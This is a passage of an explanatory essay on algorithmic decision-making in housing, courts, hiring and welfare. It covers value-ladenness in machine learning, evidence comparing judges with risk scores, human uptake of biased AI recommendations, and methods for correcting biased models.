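Suppose two groups of 1,000 people need housing, and the top rank contains 200 people from the first group and 100 from the second. With 150 homes, all of them go to people in the top rank, so about 10% of the first group and 5% of the second are housed. With 1,000 homes, everyone in the top rank gets one and the other 700 go by lot to the remaining 1,700 people, so about 53% of the first group and 47% of the second are housed. The gap is about 5 percentage points with 150 homes and 6 with 1,000, but members of the first group go from being twice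 as likely as members of the second to get a home to being only about an eighth more likely.

Moon and Guha apply the same reasoning to shelter data from a large North American city, using an imaginary policy that houses families before single adults. More of the refugee claimants are in families, so if there is housing for only 5% of people, 5.5% of refugee claimants receive it, compared with 4.4% of others. An official may see a gap of about one percentage point, while a single man in a shelter may notice that refugee claimants have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults cuts that advantage from 26% to 13%.

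They call such disparities potentially "explosive", but in their shelter example the ratio has a ceiling. When all the homes go to families, the ratio depends only on how many members of each group are in families, so further cuts don't change it. Ratios become extreme when a group has hardly anyone near the top of the list. A large ratio may also be justified if the people at the top need help much more.

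The mathematics applies equally to a ranking that a social worker makes by hand or with a checklist. It is barely relevant to insurance tables, which usually set prices instead of sharing out a fixed number of policies. Moon and Guha think a lottery or a queue may be a fairer procedure than ranking, but that ignoring acute need may be ethically or politically impossible, so they don't reject ranking. Wang and colleagues suggest a compromise for college places and research grants, in which everyone who meets a minimum standard enters a lottery. They doubt it would suit bail decisions.

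### The cost of refusing a tool

Defenders of prediction reply that refusing a tool is also a choice that has victims, who may include a patient whose infection nobody noticed or a defendant whom a judge detained on a hunch. In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, names speed, accuracy and a good record for later review among the benefits of automation. *Evolving AI-based automation* (Galetta and Hofmann, 2023) argues that public bodies might sometimes have a constitutional duty to use automated systems.

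Attempts to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, offer evidence for both sides. The American company Epic sold hundreds of hospitals a system for this purpose. Epic claimed that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the system would score the first higher 76 to 83% of the time. A 2021 study put the figure at 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. All four critics of predictive optimization co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which notes that Epic's system missed 67% of cases, but that hospitals using some other sepsis warnings had more treatment and lower mortality. A hospital that refused every such system because of Epic's failure might lose patients whom a better system would have saved.

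Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no system, leaves the flaws in place or causes other serious harm. But a risk score has alternatives besides a judge's unaided guess. Courts can reduce missed hearings by sending defendants reminders, for example, without predicting who would forget. The defenders' reply therefore works only for a tool that does better than the best available alternative, and whether a tool does so has to be tested.

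Waiting for a predictive tool to be tested can also do harm. If a sepsis warning is wrong, a doctor may waste some time and a patient may have an unnecessary blood test, so a hospital can reasonably try the system while collecting evidence. A mistaken detention takes away someone's freedom, so it is much more reasonable to demand proof before using a tool for that decision.

### When each argument would permit a system

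None of these arguments leads to a complete ban on prediction, but they suggest different conditions for its use. Wang and colleagues ask for less justification when the stakes are low, people can go elsewhere, or the decision offers an opportunity instead of imposing a burden. By that standard, a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday needs little justification.

| Objection | What would make a system acceptable |
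|---|---|
| It doesn't judge people as individuals | People can foresee what counts, add missing facts and have someone consider them |
| It can't appreciate moral reasons | A person with the time and authority to depart from the score makes any grave decision |
| It shuts the same people out everywhere | Institutions use independent systems, or offer another route to people they refuse |
| Ranking leaves some groups with little chance | The agency reserves a share for lower ranks, or uses a lottery among people with similar needs |

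Some of these conditions would require much more staff time. Velogica's makers say that human underwriters handle fewer than 5% of applications. If another 10% of applicants appealed and underwriters reviewed each case properly, their workload would roughly triple.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the explanations people have reason to want may be impossible to extract from automated systems. *Justifiability and AI* proposes giving people a moral justification of the decision instead, generally not one written by a machine. A bank could justify a decision without tracing every calculation, but it would have to be honest about what it doesn't know. An applicant who wants to correct an error would still need to know which facts about her the system used.

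Supportive uses meet the conditions most easily. A college that uses Navigate to offer tutoring lets students decline, and an unnecessary offer does little harm. But if the college has only 50 places, each unnecessary offer may take a place from a student who needed it, and the college is again ranking people for scarce help.

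## Whether a learning method can be neutral about values

Most of the disputes so far have been about the data engineers collect, the target they choose, or what an institution does with a score. The learning method, which turns the data into a model that produces the score, can look like plain mathematics. If it is, society could leave the method to engineers and argue only about the rest.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson argues that nobody can draw this line. She cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 40% of respondents thought computer programs could make decisions free of human bias. Her earlier work explained how a program can pick up bias from its data. Here she sets the data aside and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no profit motive could build a method free of values.

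### More rules than the data can decide between

Suppose everyone who repaid a bank's loans had a high income and a long-held job, and everyone who defaulted had neither. A new applicant has a high income but started her job last month. The rules "high earners repay" and "people in long-held jobs repay" both fit every past case, but only the first predicts that she will repay. More records would eliminate some rules, but others would always fit.

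Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it means a learning method has to add assumptions to the data. The obvious assumption is that the future will resemble the past. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume pointed out that justifying this assumption by its past success is circular. Johnson adds that it is too vague to help much. The new applicant, for example, resembles past borrowers of both kinds.

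Few philosophers dispute any of this. Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that the belief that machine learning can do without theory has damaged the science that relies on it. The main disagreement is about how to choose the assumptions.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call such virtues epistemic because they concern knowledge and truth. Defenders of value-free science grant that social values influence which questions scientists study, but want only epistemic virtues to influence which answers scientists accept. An engineer could follow the same principle by choosing the simplest formula that fits the loan data.

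### Simplicity and the sleeping drug

Johnson's objection draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who compared Kuhn's list of theoretical virtues with a feminist one that includes novelty and usefulness for human needs. If accepted theories have overlooked women, a preference for consistency with them favours new theories that also overlook women, while a preference for novelty favours theories that depart from them. Johnson concludes that the choice between virtues depends on social values. She also makes the stronger claim that even simplicity takes on the values of the society in which people apply it.

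Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. By her account, the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Twenty years later, researchers found that women were getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson thinks the researchers who ran the trials had treated the male body as standard because assuming one kind of body made their theory simpler.

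The case shows how an assumption can seem natural because of who has power, and it shows who gets hurt when the assumption is wrong. It is weaker evidence that epistemic and social values can't be separated, because the assumption was false, so a researcher who cared only about the truth also had a reason to test it.

Tom Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft of December 2025, distinguishes what moves a person to make a choice from what justifies it. A politician who owns a nursing home may vote for more elderly care because it will make him money, even though there are good reasons for the policy. Likewise, an engineer's assumption could have a social origin and still be well supported by evidence.

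Johnson also argues that defending epistemic virtues by appealing to epistemic virtues is circular, and that the decision to stop asking for justification must be a practical one. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, nothing ultimately justifies learning from experience, including social values.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some philosophers have looked for a mathematical version of Johnson's argument in the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald 2021) illustrates the theorem with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. The three mornings can turn out in eight ways, and there are 128 possible rules for making the predictions.

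Whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, the oatmeal can turn out either way, so each pattern of hits and misses over the three days matches one of the eight histories. Every rule is therefore right on all three days in one history, on two days in three histories, on one day in three histories, and on no days in one history. If the eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, so "same as yesterday" does no better than "the opposite of yesterday". Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

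But treating the histories as equally likely assumes that each breakfast is a fair coin toss. Even after a hundred tasty bowls, the chance of another would be one half, so no method could learn anything from past breakfasts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption.

A weaker conclusion holds without it. For any method that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another method does well. If tasty and bad oatmeal strictly alternate, predicting "same as yesterday" is always wrong and predicting the opposite is always right. So no method is best everywhere, and every method has built-in assumptions that suit some situations better than others. Computer scientists call these assumptions inductive bias, using "bias" in a neutral sense. The theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in the actual world, or that the choice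 between them must be political.

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) seeks an argument that holds for every subject, since critics can dismiss examples from politically charged sciences as special cases. As Sterkenburg reconstructs her reasoning, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another without prior assumptions. Other epistemic virtues would then need a defence that doesn't rest on accuracy, and non-epistemic values are the natural candidates to provide it.

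The last step is doubtful. A bank might assume that repayment depends more on debts than on star signs because it believes this is how money works. That assumption goes beyond the bank's own records, but the bank makes it to predict repayment accurately, and other evidence can support or contradict it.

### Methods with epistemic reasons

Sterkenburg divides a learning method into a general rule and a set of assumptions about the subject. He thinks there can be epistemic reasons for both, and supports this with three cases.

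In Bayesian inference, a person starts with probabilities for claims and revises them by a fixed formula as evidence arrives. A chemist who is already confident that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can examine one sample of a new salt and be confident about the rest. Her starting assumption is a belief about crystals. Bayesians also argue that degrees of confidence should follow the rules of probability. Someone who is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain should be willing to pay 60p for a £1 bet on each. Together the bets cost £1.20 and always return £1. Critics reply that avoiding bad bets is a practical benefit, so even this argument may not be purely epistemic.

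Classification theory offers a justification for simplicity that doesn't depend on a social preference. A common rule is to choose, from a limited set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest errors on past examples. Mathematicians have proved that if the set is simple enough and there are enough examples, this model will probably do nearly as well on new cases as the best in the set. For a bank choosing among 1,000 formulas using 10,000 loans, a standard bound gives a 95% chance that the chosen formula's error rate is within about 5 percentage points of the best one's. With only 100 loans, the margin is 46 points, which is too wide to be useful. A simpler set of models makes the guarantee stronger.

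The guarantee assumes that past and future cases are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg grants that theorists adopted this assumption partly because it makes the mathematics easier. The assumption often fails in lending, because the bank has outcomes only for people it accepted. The proof is as neutral as any other, but someone still has to decide whether to rely on it for applicants unlike those in the bank's records.

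His most practical case is a system Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from American mail. They designed the network to look for the same small features all over an image, because a feature that helps identify a digit in one corner will probably help elsewhere too. This assumption is about shapes, and there is a good epistemic reason for it.

The team made other choices without such a reason. The training procedure couldn't directly minimise the number of misread digits, so the team minimised a smoother measure, the average squared error. They also had to choose random starting values for the network. Sterkenburg calls choices like these "epistemically unforced", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Wendy Parker, and says that people inevitably make them partly on practical grounds, such as ease of computation. He leaves open whether such practical considerations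 belong with the social and ethical values that concern Johnson.

He says he isn't defending a value-free algorithm, or even a neutral stage inside one. He separated the learning method from the rest of the process to make his point clearly, but he doubts that the separation holds, because choices made at different stages affect each other. He therefore finds it plausible that social and ethical considerations also enter the design of the method. He still denies that underdetermination alone shows that epistemic reasons are really social ones.

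### The cost of being wrong

Johnson has another argument, which Sterkenburg does not rebut and describes as generally considered the strongest of its kind. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner observed that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A maker of seat-belt buckles needs more confidence in them than a maker of trouser-belt buckles does. Heather Douglas later added that scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent, because the public relies on their authority.

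Johnson applies the reasoning behind a court's cut-off to software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% would be acceptable for switching on office lights, but a self-driving car needs near-perfect accuracy.

One defence of neutrality is that a system can report a probability and let someone else decide. Northpointe's guide for COMPAS users describes five steps, of which the software performs only the first, assessment, while officials interpret the results and act on them. Rudner had anticipated this defence, and argued that settling on a probability also means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Johnson allows that computers might come closer than scientists to merely calculating probabilities, but points out that most learned systems go on to classify people or things. A defence that covers only the calculation of probabilities would therefore leave out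 much of what these systems do.

Even a model's probability estimates can depend on which measure of accuracy its designers choose. Take two equally large groups of defendants, A and B, with true reoffending rates of 10% and 65%. One model estimates 1% for A and 65% for B. Another estimates 10% for A and 50% for B. The first model is better by average squared error, but the second is better by the logarithmic score, another standard measure, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Both measures give their best score when every estimate matches the true rate, so neither is less scientific than the other. But if a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 60%, it will detain all of group B under the first model and nobody under the second.

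A model that estimated both rates correctly would score best on either measure, so better data can remove the need to choose between them. Until then, an engineer who picks squared error for convenience has no social reason for a choice that may determine who goes to jail. The example supports Johnson's conclusion, but through Sterkenburg's approach of looking closely at one technical decision.

### Where the choices arise in a risk score

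Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that learned systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decisions, because building them requires trade-offs. He identifies six stages at which developers of a tool for predicting reoffending make these trade-offs. The right-hand column gives an example of a choice a developer might face at each stage.

| Stage | Example of a choice |
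|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Predict who will reoffend, or who would benefit from help finding work |
| Data and what the model should be able to do | Count arrests or convictions as offending |
| Accuracy and explainability | Use 137 answers, or a few facts that a defendant can check |
| Fairness | Equalise predictive value or false positive rates |
| Form of the output | Report a percentage, or the words "high risk" |
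| Openness in use | Publish the formula or keep it secret |

Some choices on the list can be settled without appealing to social values. Buchholz and a co-author dispute the common view that only such values can decide between accuracy and an interpretable model. In some cases the interpretable model gives up very little accuracy, as with the model that used only two facts and nearly matched COMPAS.

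Johnson treats the fairness measures like the other assumptions that a learning method needs, while Sterkenburg prefers to see them as part of the goal, which people set before the method starts looking for a model that meets it. Either way, somebody has to choose a measure and answer for it, so a developer can't use Sterkenburg's distinction to avoid that responsibility.

### What the disagreement changes

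Johnson and Sterkenburg both hold that learning always requires more than data, and that no system in real use is value-free. They disagree about whether epistemic reasons remain distinct once social values are involved, and this affects how an outsider should examine a system.

Johnson wants ethical review boards for machine learning, similar to the boards that approve research on human subjects, to examine the design of the method as well as the data and the use. Such a board could use Sterkenburg's distinction to sort engineers' reasons for their design choices. If the reason is a claim about the world, such as that men and women need the same dose, the board can ask for evidence. If the reason is convenience, the board can ask the engineer to try the alternative, for example by training the model again with a different measure of error. If no one's decision changes, the engineers can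 make the choice. If decisions do change, as they did for group B, the people responsible for the court should make the choice and defend it.

Companies could misuse either position. If every assumption counts as political, a company could dismiss a critic who found a factual mistake by saying that her assumptions are political too. A company could also claim that its method has a neutral technical core, and use that claim to avoid showing outsiders the choices that determine who is detained. The second danger seems greater at present, because vendors already keep formulas secret and courts accept their cut-offs without discussion.

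## Whether learned systems are more biased than the people they replace

A board that finds fault with a court's risk score must still ask how judges would decide without it, because people discriminate too. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2004 that American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names. In New York City, judges grant pretrial release to a smaller share of Black defendants than white defendants. The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attribute two-thirds of that gap to judges treating Black and white defendants of equal risk differently. They could estimate this because courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of defendants.

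### A model against New York's judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a model could choose which defendants to release better than New York's judges could. The data couldn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges to address part of this problem.

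Suppose lenient judges release 900 of every 1,000 defendants, and strict judges release 800 of a similar 1,000. Of the 900, 135 go on to miss court or commit a crime. The researchers use the model to rank the 900 by risk and, on paper, jail the riskiest 100. If 50 of the 135 are among those 100, 85 remain among the 800 still free. If 110 of the 800 people released by the strict judges missed court or committed a crime, the model has done better than those judges with the same number in jail. The outcomes are known for everyone the model would release, because a judge actually released them.

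This method can only make a lenient judge stricter. To estimate what would happen if the model ranked every defendant, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The paper mainly uses "crime" to mean failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. In this simulation, the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, and it could do so while also reducing racial disparities. The gains would be smaller if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records don't show.

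Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News reported in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* The figure is a minimum, so it doesn't show whether most judges predict well or badly.

### Inspecting a model and inspecting a mind

A second argument for machines is that they make discrimination easier to prove. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that the law forbids discrimination, but human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated. People who build software have to specify what they want and which values they are trading off, and an investigator can examine those choices.

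Joe Collier tested the selection program at St George's by having the same candidate entered twice, the second time with a different race and sex. Nobody could have run that test on a human selector, who would have recognised the second form and might not have known the reasons for the first decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues say these benefits depend on the right legal requirements. Collier needed access to the program, and a defendant has no such access when a vendor keeps its formula secret. An investigator who inspects the software also learns little about a judge who sees the score and then decides for herself, which is how most courts use these tools.

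### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the version the state used from March 2011. A pending case added 7 points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse 2, and a prior felony conviction 1. Judges learned only whether the total made a defendant low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 to 24). In June 2011 the legislature began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. These defendants made up 90% of cases, but judges had previously spared only 32% of them money bail.

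If judges had always followed the recommendation, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), it rose by 4, from 63% to 67%.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) uses 142,089 cases from 2011 to 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. It compares the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with the change for high-risk defendants, who didn't. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants without money bail by 17.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 31%, but raised the share of Black defendants by only 9.4 points, from 30%. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score had fared about equally. Afterwards, judges departed from the lenient recommendation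 more often when the defendant was Black.

Most of this racial difference arose because judges in counties with many Black defendants followed the recommendation less often than other judges, rather than because individual judges followed it differently by race. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the recommendation, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

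Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets a judge share the blame with the legislature if the person she releases commits a crime. Everybody can see that mistake, but nobody finds out if she jails someone harmless. Kentucky's judges are elected, and those in racially mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation protected them less.

Who was more biased here depends on the comparison. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The judges' actual decisions produced a gap of 9.3 points. But more Black defendants avoided money bail than before the reform, although white defendants gained more and the gap widened, as in the imaginary eye-screening example.

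### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just below the score's cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people it recommended for an alternative punishment got one.

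Overall, Virginia incarcerated as many nonviolent offenders as before, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. One reason for the disappointing results is that the score rated young defendants as riskier, but judges were reluctant to punish them more for that. If judges had fully followed the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4.

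This weakens the New York simulation. A judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may understand the risk and accept it, but the simulation would count her decision as an error. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research may have underestimated how well judges predict.

They found no effect on racial disparities across the state, though their data can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores. In simulations, racial disparities might have increased slightly if judges had always followed the tool. So in Virginia, unlike in Kentucky, there is no sign that following the tool more closely would have narrowed the gap between races.

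Stevenson and Doleac reached a similar conclusion in the version they published in 2024. If judges had strictly followed the risk score, fewer people would have been incarcerated, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Whether judges were right to depart from the score therefore depends partly on how much leniency young offenders deserve, which forecasting cannot settle.

### Newer evidence from courts

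The Kentucky and Virginia results concern old scoring systems and judges who used them up to 25 years ago. They are useful history, but they can't show how judges will treat current software.

Newer research still finds that judges often overrule algorithms. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, reports that judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. That figure may overstate the assessment's influence, because judges may have made some of the same decisions without it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports that a randomised trial found that showing judges the assessment's score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

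*Man and machine* describes research from 2025 in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A model predicted these judges' decisions better when it was given facts from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's advice, which suggests that the judges were using relevant information the algorithm lacked. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

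It would be a mistake to defend or condemn human discretion in general. A court could examine which judges' departures from an algorithm's recommendations turn out well and what those judges notice, then share the findings with everyone.

### When people follow a biased recommendation

Employers often rely on people to catch a hiring system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey finding that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. The paper's own experiment tested whether human review would correct racial bias.

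The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States, of whom 528 gave usable data, covering 1,526 selection rounds. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and pick three to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who passed this check by rejecting him therefore had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

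Participants first chose without help, then saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the recommendations and based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked résumés. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | How often the recommendations favoured white candidates | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
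| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Without a biased system, people showed no significant racial preference, so the software was the source of the bias in this case. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. The recommendations also swayed some participants who called them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before choosing seemed to shift preferences against racial stereotypes by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

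The experiment probably overstates how readily an experienced recruiter would follow a biased recommendation. Because four candidates were equally good, participants lost nothing by doing so, and each saw too few rounds to notice a pattern. A recruiter who had watched a system reject Black applicants for a month might become suspicious. But many real applicants are also hard to separate, and a recommendation is most likely to determine who is chosen in those cases. Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher, explained in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

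### When people absorb a system's bias

A biased system may also change the judgements people make when they aren't looking at its answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people.

In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, exaggerating the pattern much as the captioning system did with women cooks. Another 50 people then did the task, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from 50% "more sad" to an average of 56%, and reached 61% by the end. People who saw other people's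 answers instead showed no such change.

Part of the effect arose because participants believed a machine had given the answers. They changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 17% when they thought it was another person.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving right. One algorithm overstated the figure by about 25 percentage points on average. After people worked with it, their own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the bias reached 5 points. People absorbed only a small part of the error, but they underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

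The third experiment is closer to hiring. Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot don't know how long such effects last, so the experiments are better evidence that people can learn a system's bias than that they will keep it for years.

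### A person who makes the final decision

Many rules and guidelines treat a human decision-maker as the main safeguard against biased software. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, in which the researchers who ran the hiring experiment discuss its lessons, argues that such policies fall short. Evidence from courts complicates this argument, because judges often overrule the software's recommendations. But they may overrule good recommendations as well as bad ones, and may do so more for one race than another.

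A reviewer who often overrules a tool isn't necessarily a good check on it. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 800 are right. A reviewer who never disagrees leaves all 200 mistakes in place. One who overrules 30% of the recommendations, without being able to tell which are wrong, corrects 60 mistakes and creates 240 new ones, so the number of right decisions falls from 800 to 620. If a wrong yes and a wrong no matter equally, overruling helps on balance only when more than half of the overruled recommendations were wrong.

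Employers sometimes suggest that people form their own opinion before they see the system's. This should keep people from simply copying the system, but Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answers first, and those answers still became more biased over time. A firm could have some recruiters work without the system for part of each month and compare their choices with everyone else's. It could also give reviewers facts that the system lacks and later tell them how their decisions turned out.

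Someone who thinks, as Eggert does, that a defendant is owed a judge capable of mercy can want a person in charge even if the person predicts less accurately than software. That is a reason to give the judge time and authority, but it doesn't justify assuming that she will remove the software's bias.

### What would settle the comparison

A court can't learn from a simulation how its judges will respond to a score, as Virginia discovered. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning cases to different ways of deciding and tracking the outcomes. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Utah, offers a way to compare a judge alone, a judge with the score, and the score alone. The results of using the score alone can be estimated under stated assumptions, without letting the software decide real cases. Those assumptions are more believable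 because the researchers had all the information the judges had.

How researchers run a trial can change its result. If the same judge sees the score in some cases and not in others, she may apply what she learns from it to the cases where she doesn't see it, and the trial will then understate the score's effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that a judge's willingness to follow a score depends partly on the experiment. One solution is to randomise twice, first the share of cases in which each judge sees the score, then which cases those are.

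Such trials must be large to detect changes in a racial gap. If judges detain about 30% of defendants, and half the defendants are Black and half white, a trial comparing two ways of deciding needs about 16,500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point change in the gap. It needs more if decisions by the same judge tend to be alike. A small trial that finds no racial effect is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

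Researchers should also report several measures of fairness for both the judges and the software, including detention rates, false positive rates, the share of detained people who were dangerous, and the risk of the borderline cases in each group. Because these measures conflict, a tool may be fairer than judges by one measure and less fair by another. Researchers should compare absolute outcomes too, because Kentucky's recommendation helped Black defendants while widening the racial gap.

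Some decisions have no later outcome that shows who was right. A university can learn whether a student it admitted graduates, but not whether it should have preferred her to a musician with lower grades. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment in selective college admissions, therefore measures how much an algorithm's output changes decisions, without assuming that there is a correct answer. The university can learn from such a trial how much the software changes its decisions, and for which applicants, but it still has to decide whether the changes are improvements.

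## Whether bias can be removed by correcting the system

An institution that finds bias in its software can try to correct the software before going back to human judgment alone. Its engineers can change the data, the training objective or the cut-off.

### Data, objective and cut-off

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, the records show that 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffended. Engineers can reweight these records, making some past cases count for more than others during training. Suppose each reoffender in the first group counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else in it as 1.3, while in the second group the weights are 1.75 and about 0.81. The weighted base rate is then 35% in both groups, so the weighted records give a model no basis for linking group to reoffending. This brings the labels closer to the truth if heavier policing produced the original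 gap. But if the groups really did reoffend at different rates, the model will underestimate risk in the first group and overestimate it in the second.

Engineers can change the objective by adding a penalty for unequal performance. In the earlier example, ordinary training selected a face-recognition model that got 1% of a large group and 30% of a small group wrong over one that got 3% of each wrong. If training instead minimises the overall error rate plus a tenth of the gap between the groups' error rates, the first model scores 5.35 (2.45 plus 2.9) and the second scores 3, so training selects the second. For every 10,000 faces, this means 135 fewer mistakes in the small group and 190 more in the large group. Somebody has to choose the penalty's weight, though in this example any weight above about 2% gives the same result.

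The bank could change the cut-off without changing the model, lending to minority applicants who score at least 0.85 and keeping 0.9 for everyone else. It would accept many reliable people it used to refuse. But it would lose £50 on average on each applicant who scores 0.85, and it would treat some applicants with the same score differently because of their group. It would also need to know each new applicant's group, whereas the other two corrections can work with group information about past cases only.

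### Equally accurate models with different effects

Correcting a system's bias doesn't always make it less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 200 of them from a minority. One model relies on how long applicants have held their jobs and another on how regularly they have paid their rent. Each model misjudges 100 applicants. The job model misjudges 60 majority applicants (7.5%) and 40 minority applicants (20%). Its error rate is higher for the minority because insecure work has given many reliable minority applicants short job records. The rent model misjudges 80 majority and 20 minority applicants, which is 10% of each group. A bank that had trained only the job model might think it couldn't close the gap in error rates without losing accuracy.

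Such alternatives exist because recorded traits overlap, so different combinations of them can predict about equally well. Training also starts from random values, so repeated runs can produce different models. Two models that are each right about 90% of people can disagree about as many as 20% of them, if their errors fall on entirely different people, while at 99% accuracy they can disagree about 2% at most. A search for a less discriminatory model therefore has the widest range of models to choose from where predictions are poor, as they are for reoffending.

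The bank could train a few hundred models with different inputs, penalties and starting values, keep those within half a percentage point of the best accuracy, and choose the one with the smallest gap. It would then have to check that model on new cases, because the small gap could be due to chance. If 100 models all truly get 15% of minority applicants wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the best result in a test with 200 minority applicants will appear to be only about 9% wrong. Someone also has to decide which gap should be small. If one group really repays less often, no search among accurate models will make approval rates equal.

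### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam spent years correcting a model meant to find faulty welfare applications. The city then gave several versions of the model to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a copy of MIT Technology Review's article, describes the project from inside the city government. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the statistics.

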